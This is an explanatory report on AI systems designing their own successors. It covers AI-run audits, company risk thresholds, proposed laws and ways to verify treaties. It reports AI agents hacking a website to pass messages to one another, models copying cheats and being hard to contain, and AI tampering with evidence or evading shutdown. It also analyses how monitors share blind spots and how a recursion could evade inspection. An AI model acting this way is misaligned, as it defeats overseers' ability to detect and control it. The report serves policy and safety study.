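If AIs designed their own successors, they would also do much of this upgrading, which would make the reasoning for trusting them circular. Staff would trust a new model because a monitor passed it, trust the monitor because an AI tested it, and trust that AI because an earlier monitor passed it. If the first AI had a blind spot, later checks might not reveal it.

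Anthropic already works partly in this way. After its hacking incidents, it ran a simple search over 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years, so it was unrealistic for people to do the review themselves. The company found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

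People do better when they have a reason to trust a result beyond the AI's own report. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, relied on AI agents and missed a set of records from tests with internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while preparing material requested by METR, an outside evaluator, which led them to the fourth incident that the agents had overlooked.

Developers can also measure how good an AI auditor is by deliberately training a model with a hidden flaw and checking whether the auditor finds it. If a new model has a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault, and an auditor that never raises false alarms reports none, the remaining chance of a fault depends on how many such faults the auditor catches. If it catches 95 per cent, the remaining chance is about 1 per cent. If it catches only half, the chance is 11 per cent. If it shares the model's fault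 and always overlooks it, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic uses its experience with deliberately adversarial training as one of several arguments that its models have no severe hidden misalignment, but on that evidence alone it rates such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

A model from another developer might catch faults that a laboratory's own models miss, if it has different blind spots. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 would have been a useful dissenter among OpenAI's models. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a laboratory couldn't just rely on one company's model to be honest. It could use an old model whose behavior people know well, but that model would fall further behind the ones it was checking with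 every generation.

Some safety work produces results that people can check for themselves, such as a proof that a piece of isolation software can't be breached. AIs could do a lot of this work without anyone having to trust them. No one has a comparable proof that a model is honest. Until someone does, the safeguards are weakest at the model's honesty, which matters most once a model can defeat the other layers.

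### Why METR accepted that the risk was low

Anthropic's August risk report argued that its models' misalignment had a low chance of causing catastrophic harm. It first claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious things unnoticed. It then argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several milder kinds.

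METR's evaluators agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, but mainly for the first of these reasons, the limits of the models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would realize.

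The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing offers little reassurance about a recursion. When a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, a more capable successor loses that safety, and the purpose of a recursion is to produce more capable successors as fast as possible. Anthropic itself lists two relevant weaknesses in its argument: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

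Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at the tests. For now, the best-supported reason to think the models are safe is one that will stop being true, and the methods that would have to replace it are the least developed.

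### What staff thought of the unreleased models

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. These sources described models far more powerful than any on sale, which staff had found hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

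*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models. In response to the Axios story, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

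These accounts are hard to assess. The sources may be the most worried people in each company, and neither company has published the tests they had in mind. But they are among the few people who have seen the models, and METR's reason for thinking Anthropic's July models were safe might not apply to stronger ones.

Anthropic's answer is right about AI that designs its own successors. A company that doesn't release its strongest model can still use it to help develop the next one. Withholding the model would protect customers and keep it from criminals, but it would still be doing the work in which a hidden fault could cause the most lasting damage. Fewer outsiders could examine it, because Gray Swan tests models when companies release them, although proposed laws would give government evaluators earlier access.

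## Company thresholds and proposed laws to limit the pace

In December 2026, companies had themselves written most of the rules for AI models they used only internally. Leading developers specify in advance how much AI must accelerate AI research before they should take stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines this threshold in unusual detail, and Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the threshold.

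### How Anthropic's threshold works

Anthropic's threshold is met if its models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automated research.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the definition concerns how fast models improve, not how much staff get done, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was unclear.

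The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic excluded cases where progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

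Neither test measures whether people still direct the work. A company could let mediocre agents run its research unsupervised without triggering either test. Another company could trigger the speed test even though its staff approved every experiment.

Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, and internal testing that finds more ways round its safeguards than its paid outside bug hunters do. It would report on all this publicly, with at least one outside reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the testing goal on 6 October, ahead of schedule, by comparing an automated attacker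 with outside bug hunters on its biological weapons filters. Because these filters are designed to guard against dangerous customers, they do little to protect against a flawed successor.

Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to stop. It recommends that every developer that reaches this point make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, accounting for the possibility that AIs have tampered with the evidence. But Anthropic won't commit to following that recommendation if other developers don't. Until February 2026, its policy promised adequate safeguards regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

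Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and uses that lead to make the safety argument. In the second, all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither situation covers a close race among companies that can't verify one another's safeguards, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause in such a race.

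### A threshold met on expectation

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions of the share prospectus in which Anthropic made the announcement. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

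The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since this judgment concerns a single model and the other statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

It is sensible for a company to warn of an acceleration it expects, because benchmarks show one only after the research behind it is finished, and waiting for proof could make the warning a generation too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

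Investors were the immediate audience. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. A company selling that much stock has a legal reason to disclose serious risks early and a commercial reason to appear ahead of its competitors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. But according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, Anthropic said in the November revision that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control. These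 positions are compatible if AIs do nearly all the work and people still approve it, but saying there is no plan to remove those people is a weaker commitment than a rule against it.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have comparable thresholds. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. Both companies may have changed their rules since, as Anthropic did five times between February and July 2026.

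| Company | What crosses the line | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles in pace, or models could replace all research staff | Log and monitor its AI development, strengthen security, publish reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
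| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or can automate any Google team that works on improving AI | Guard the model's weights more closely and review a safety case before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI sets the strictest response, a halt, but also the highest threshold for speed. Its speed test would require a halt only after four months at five times the 2024 pace, which amounts to 20 months of progress at that year's pace. OpenAI could stop sooner if it recognised that it had a superhuman researcher. At a lower threshold, roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, it requires tighter security but no halt. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", so it can decide when the rule applies.

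If all three companies doubled their pace, only Anthropic's speed test would clearly apply, and it requires no pause. No outsider could enforce any of these rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. The board and an independent trust must also approve, but only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway.

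### From an option to slow down to a draft law

The companies' requests for outside rules became more specific during 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, its June paper on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic warned that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of losing control. It thought the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier AI. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Its condition, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms.

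In another June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate pause. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

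In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, the company's first attempt at legislation. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

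Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed much more. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz interprets the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

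### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would do

The wait would interrupt the loop at the point where a new model starts to speed up work on its successor. Its effect depends on how long a generation takes and on whether the company stops work during the wait or continues with the older model. The table assumes that the older model does research half as fast as the new one, which is an invented figure, and counts a month as 30 days.

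| Normal cycle | Wait | Cycle if work stops | Cycle if the older model carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 days | 8 months (75% of normal pace) | 7 months (86%) |
| 6 months | 90 days | 9 months (67%) | 7.5 months (80%) |
| 2 months | 60 days | 4 months (50%) | 3 months (67%) |
| 2 months | 90 days | 5 months (40%) | 3.5 months (57%) |

A rule requiring a 90-day pause between generations slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. If AIs could produce a new generation in a week, the rule would hold them to fewer than four generations a year. This is useful because regulators wouldn't have to know in advance how fast the loop would run.

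Developers could get round the waiting rule, though. The wait applies to a "much stronger" model, so a company could make ten models in a row, each 10 per cent better than the last, and argue that none of them qualified. The tenth would be about 2.6 times as good as the model the company started with. To prevent this, a regulator would need to compare each new model with the last one it had cleared. The rule also limits the number of steps but not their size, so a company might respond by taking fewer, larger steps, which would be harder to test for safety.

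If the older model is nearly as good as the new one, the wait hardly slows the work. On a two-month cycle, a model that works at 80 per cent of the new one's speed would finish the next generation in 75 days, before a 90-day wait had ended. The newest model would never help to build its immediate successor. The wait may still be useful, since people would have had longer to study the model that did the work.

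How much a delay improves safety depends on what people find during it. METR's examination of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, which would fit within 90 days but not 60. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its hacking incidents, long enough for more than three generations on a two-month cycle. A delay with no tests, or with no one able to refuse permission at the end, would mostly postpone the risk.

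### Three American bills

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Congress had no consensus and President Trump opposed regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

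| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside the company | No internal-use check reported | Approval applies to release | Government tests before internal use |
| Who may stop a model or its training | Government may block dangerous models | Regulator may refuse a licence for release | Commerce Secretary may issue emergency halts; the regulator may limit growth in capabilities |
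| When it would take effect | No date reported | No date reported | Emergency halts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The first version, from July, had Republican sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version's independent audits, incident reports and duties that increased with the developer's size. These requirements would at least give officials more information.

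Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company could use each model to build the next without releasing any of them, so approval at release would come too late in the process.

The draft SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses a recursion. Its regulator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and could require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and might notice if people stopped checking. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

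The bill's 18-month delay is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. In 18 months, there could be three generations of AI if each took six months to develop, or nine if each took two. The emergency power would be available during the delay, but officials would have to know there was an emergency, and the embedded evaluators who could tell them might not yet be in place.

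The White House has moved ahead of Congress despite Trump's opposition to regulation. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Because no statute sets this requirement, the administration could quickly tighten or loosen it. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the current practice into law.

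### What existing laws require for internal use

California already regulates some internal use of frontier models. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

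The law gives California information but no power to halt training or limit its pace. If each model took two months to build its successor, a quarterly summary could describe a model that had already done so. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the sum Anthropic hoped to raise.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so less serious warning signs may fall outside it. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it to post messages to one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

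The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. But the duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, and its explanatory text excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others.

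Lawyers could argue that a model that builds next year's commercial product is essential to that product. If regulators rejected the argument, a company could sell one model in Europe, keep a stronger one for research, and owe the EU very little information about the stronger one.

### Capture, China and half-measures

Axios's December article *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the charge that a leading company shapes the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself. 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* reports that critics had made the same accusation in June and thought Anthropic particularly wanted to hold back developers of open models. One market analyst summed up Anthropic's message as a request to let it stay ahead while everyone else stopped.

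Hashim thought the leaked October bill served Anthropic's business interests, which gives this suspicion some support. Rich companies can also afford audits and licences more easily. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it most hurts whichever company has the strongest new model. A law could limit regulatory capture by applying only to the largest developers and letting officials, not companies, choose the evaluators. Whether embedded evaluators would detect a recursion is a separate question from Anthropic's motives.

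Opponents who fear falling behind China have a more substantial objection. If the United States is six months ahead, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, and both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed, a wait imposed only on American companies would erode that lead. A full 90-day stop in each development cycle would eliminate it in about 18 months if cycles last six months, or in ten months if they last two. If the companies kept working with the older model during the wait, the lead would last 30 and 14 months respectively. It would shrink more slowly if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, because there would be less to copy.

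This is a strong argument against one country waiting again and again indefinitely. It is weaker against a country using part of its lead to wait once, before the step that worries people most. It also assumes that the leading country would still control what it had built.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced a bill in September to ban superintelligence outright, think a short wait is far too little. In their view, 90 days helps only if developers already know how to make a much stronger model safe and just need time to do it. If nobody knows how, the tests at the end of the wait will either miss the problem or find one that nobody can fix. The government would then need the power to extend the wait until someone could. The power to block risky training that Amodei proposes could serve that purpose, but only if officials were willing to use it against the country's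 most valuable companies.

### Where one country's law stops

An American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and probably their research in foreign data centres. It couldn't place an evaluator inside a Chinese company or delay a foreign government's secret project. The US government can restrict chip exports, but in the first week of December members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about any diversion.

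Domestic laws can also have gaps. The EU's AI Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that took over the development of AI that designs its own successors could exempt itself from the rules it wrote for companies.

A law also does not limit what a laboratory abroad does with a stolen model. While Anthropic was on the third day of a 90-day wait, the laboratory could already have begun building the next generation with a copy of the same weights.

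## International agreements and how they could be verified

Only an agreement between governments could bind a laboratory abroad. Chinese and Western scientists proposed one starting point in March 2024, when they met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is a short list of "red lines", or activities that states would declare unacceptable. The first is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes making new AI of similar or greater ability, so the rule covers AI that designs its own successors.

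### What became of the Beijing red line

The wording could prohibit building a model that is able to run AI research alone, or only letting a model do so. On the first reading, a company could cross the line by building such a model, even if staff never let it try. On the second, a company complies as long as a person approves each step, and a manager who signs whatever the agents propose would probably meet that condition. By December 2026 no company had reported crossing the line in the second sense. Whether one had crossed it in the first depends on how good the research would have to be.

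A limit set at AI self-improvement has an advantage over one set at superintelligence, because states would reach it earlier, while they could still enforce it.

The scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs on the second day of the meeting. The officials were enthusiastic, according to the research nonprofit FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. At a meeting in Venice that September, participants worked on ways to keep anyone from crossing the lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a proposal for national safety authorities to register advanced models and prepare together for emergencies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out another, which would require developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross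 the lines. This would move the burden of proof from the regulator to the company, which would have to show that its AI wasn't designing its own successors.

Others have since taken up the idea but have not agreed on a text. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records a 2025 meeting in Athens where participants discussed red lines in seven areas, including loss of control. No specific line had everyone's support. No major government had put the Beijing line into a binding agreement by December 2026.

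### A slow recursion under joint supervision

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, ends with a proposal that would allow AI to design its own successors. Once deterrence had kept states from reckless projects, they could develop superintelligence together, slowly and under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. The proposal is a sketch that does not specify who would own the computers, how slowly development would proceed, or what each country would receive.

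Joint supervision would change whose judgement of the risk counts. Suppose three governments put the chance of losing control at 3, 10 and 25 per cent. In a race, the most optimistic government starts first and everybody bears the consequences. In a joint project where each government can veto the next generation of AI, work can't proceed until the most worried one is satisfied. That could take a very long time, and a government could also use its veto to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

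Sharing the benefits removes much of the reason to race, but the recursion would be no safer for it. The small model used earlier for a government's choice valued the status quo at 0.5 and a loss of control at −4. If a joint success is worth 0.9 to each participant, then

value of the joint project = 0.9 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 0.9 − 4.9p

which beats the status quo only if p, the risk of losing control, is below about 8 per cent. The limit for a government acting alone was 10 per cent, because it hoped to keep the whole prize. Participants who share should therefore be slightly more cautious, and none of them has to fear the others' victory.

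The project's success would also create a danger, because each participant would learn how to use AI to design its successors. A government that left after the third generation could keep its staff's knowledge, and perhaps a copy of the weights, and continue alone at full speed. The supervisors could split the keys to the weights so that no single government could use them, but the staff would still know how to run the process.

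### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

MIRI's researchers want states to stop before reaching this point. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce it, the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

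The coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to do that much training at half their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Amount of training | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 unmonitored chips |
|---|---|---|
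| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to 15 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24, for a new model | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only | 15 days to 4 years |
| More than 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned | More than 5 months |
| More than 10^24, for a new model | Banned | More than 4 years |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025, took about four times as much training as the draft would allow. A cheat with sixteen chips would struggle to train a forbidden new model, because it would take four years and have to stay hidden throughout. But the same cheat could give an old model a forbidden amount of further training in about five months. Sixteen chips have too little memory to retrain the largest models in the ordinary way, which reduces this risk somewhat.

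Limits on computing power would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls threefold each year as methods improve. After three years at that rate, a single H100 chip could do what takes 27 today, which is more than the sixteen the treaty permits. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

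The draft would therefore also have states ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. In monitored training, developers could use only approved methods, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of illegal research. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary espionage.

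Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips, and members could eventually disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Any unauthorised development above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a halt. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers. The halt might last decades, until alignment research had a record of solving such problems over many years. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough.

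In 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a less drastic plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor describes it as a temporary American and Chinese pause in frontier research while developers build safeguards. A critic objects in *ai 2040 plan a* that the plan does nothing to stop research that might uncover more dangerous methods. If training efficiency triples each year, as estimated, two years of unrestricted research would make training nine times more efficient. If states then lifted the limit on computing, the first new model could benefit from the whole gain at once. But the estimate comes from years when researchers could run ever larger experiments, and a pause would slow their progress.

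### How inspectors would check, step by step

Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them, but existing ones are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from insiders. They don't want to rely on voluntary declarations, because each government would assume the other was hiding something.

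A small gap in the count could be serious. A thousand uncounted H100s running at half speed could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about 23 days. If the world had ten million such chips (a hypothetical figure), inspectors who found 99.99 per cent would still miss a thousand. Even a complete count doesn't show who is using the chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

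Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can guard them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's fences and entrances as highly feasible within two years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring of missile plants under the START treaty. Most data centres already have security cameras, so foreign inspectors would need access to those cameras or permission to install their own and point them at the chips. Measuring a building's electricity use is less dependable where old and new chips run side by side.

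Finding out what the chips compute is harder. One approach works like a financial audit. The operator declares each job in advance, and a sealed device attached to the chips records samples of the work as it happens. Inspectors pick records at random and repeat those parts of the calculation on computers they trust. If the results don't match the declaration, the operator has lied about the job.

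Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the recorded computation. If a forbidden job takes up 1 per cent of the records, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding some of it. If it takes up 0.1 per cent, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. This assumes that the device records everything and that repeating a calculation exposes a false record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several. Some are built into chips, some use separate devices and some rely on people such as whistleblowers. Many of the technical layers still had to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

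An honest operator might still refuse inspection, because the records contain its most valuable methods. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that examine everything and report only whether the rules have been broken. Both governments would first agree on the inspecting model and the exact question it would answer. The model would then run on a sealed machine inside the data centre, give a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant", and be erased. A thousand such verdicts contain at most a thousand bits of information, so they could leak very little.

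Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI inspector, and both would have to trust that the inspector was reliable. They could test it on planted violations, but it might still share the blind spots of the AI it examines, and people could not check its reasoning from a one-word verdict.

Governments need a way to act on what they detect. A joint off-switch would let either government stop a shared project. In one design, chips work only while they hold a permit that both governments have signed and that expires every few days. If either government stops signing, the chips stop working when the current permit expires. This is safer than a switch that sends a "stop" command, because an attacker, or an AI acting to avoid shutdown, could block the command but would have to forge a permit to keep the chips running. The political drawback is that a government could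 threaten to shut down the other's hospitals and banks if their computers relied on the same chips, so the permits would probably have to be confined to research clusters. The switch would not affect unregistered chips.

| Method | Existing basis | Still missing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, export licences, satellite images | An agreed international register, and a way to find hidden stock |
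| Inspecting data centres | Cameras, guarded entrances, arms-control precedents | Permission for rival governments' inspectors to enter |
| Checking what chips compute | Research designs and some security features in chips | Devices that both governments would trust |
| AI inspectors | AI that companies use to search their own records | A model that both governments accept, and proof that it is reliable |
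| Joint off-switch | An owner's power to turn off its own machines | Tamper-resistant permits that two governments control |

### How a recursion could pass the inspection

Most of these methods would detect a large training run more easily than an AI designing its successor. An AI that reads code, proposes an experiment and writes up the result is doing inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, and so is an AI answering customers' requests. Ten thousand agents designing a successor could run on the same chips as ten thousand agents writing tax software, and draw a similar amount of power.

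AIs that design their successors needn't run large experiments. A monitored cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half speed completes 10^22 operations in about 34 minutes, so it could do more than forty training runs of that size a day, each small enough to need no approval under MIRI's draft agreement. AIs could use these runs to find better methods before training the next model, or to improve the existing model in steps. The draft makes this harder by counting a large search over training settings as a single run and by banning the research itself. It is still unknown whether thousands of small experiments would be enough to improve the largest models.

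In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that states must stop before anyone trains an AI that could largely automate AI development. After that, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. By August 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and METR later judged that AI had caused most of a doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improved. A government that adopted the draft unchanged in December 2026 would probably fail to address the more important half of the problem, the use of models.

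Automation also weakens the draft's way of policing research. Interviews and whistleblowers can work when tens of thousands of people hold the necessary skills, but they work less well when one company has 30,000 agents that can do much of the same work and only a few dozen staff know what the agents are for. Inspectors could read the agents' messages instead. Agents might also report violations, as some did when others cheated at Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, but a company hiding AI that was designing its own successors would probably not give them a way to reach an inspector.

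To identify a recursion, inspectors would have to take a finished model and trace who proposed each change from its predecessor, who read the evidence, who approved the training run and how long that person spent on it. An approval four seconds after a 200-page report arrived is a fair sign that nobody read the report. Companies already keep many of these records. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic were probably the closest thing so far to such an inspection, but METR was there by invitation. A treaty inspector would not need the company's goodwill, or its permission to report a violation.

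The chance of detection also depends on how often inspectors visit. Suppose a secret recursion lasts six months and each visit has an even chance of exposing it. Quarterly inspections would allow two visits and a 75 per cent chance of finding it, while monthly inspections would allow six visits and a 98 per cent chance. The 98 per cent figure is too high if the same cover story would fool the inspectors every time.

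Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* favours a more radical solution, in which countries open their AI research to one another, see which methods look dangerous and stop using them. This would be a better way than counting chips to detect AI that designs its own successors. But it would also give every participant the means to build such AI, and companies would lose the secrets that make them valuable.

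The two treaty designs pose different problems for inspectors. Under a halt, they have to establish that no AI anywhere is designing its own successors. Under joint supervision, they can watch the main project from inside, but they also have to judge whether the next generation is safe and still make sure that no participant is running a faster project elsewhere.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

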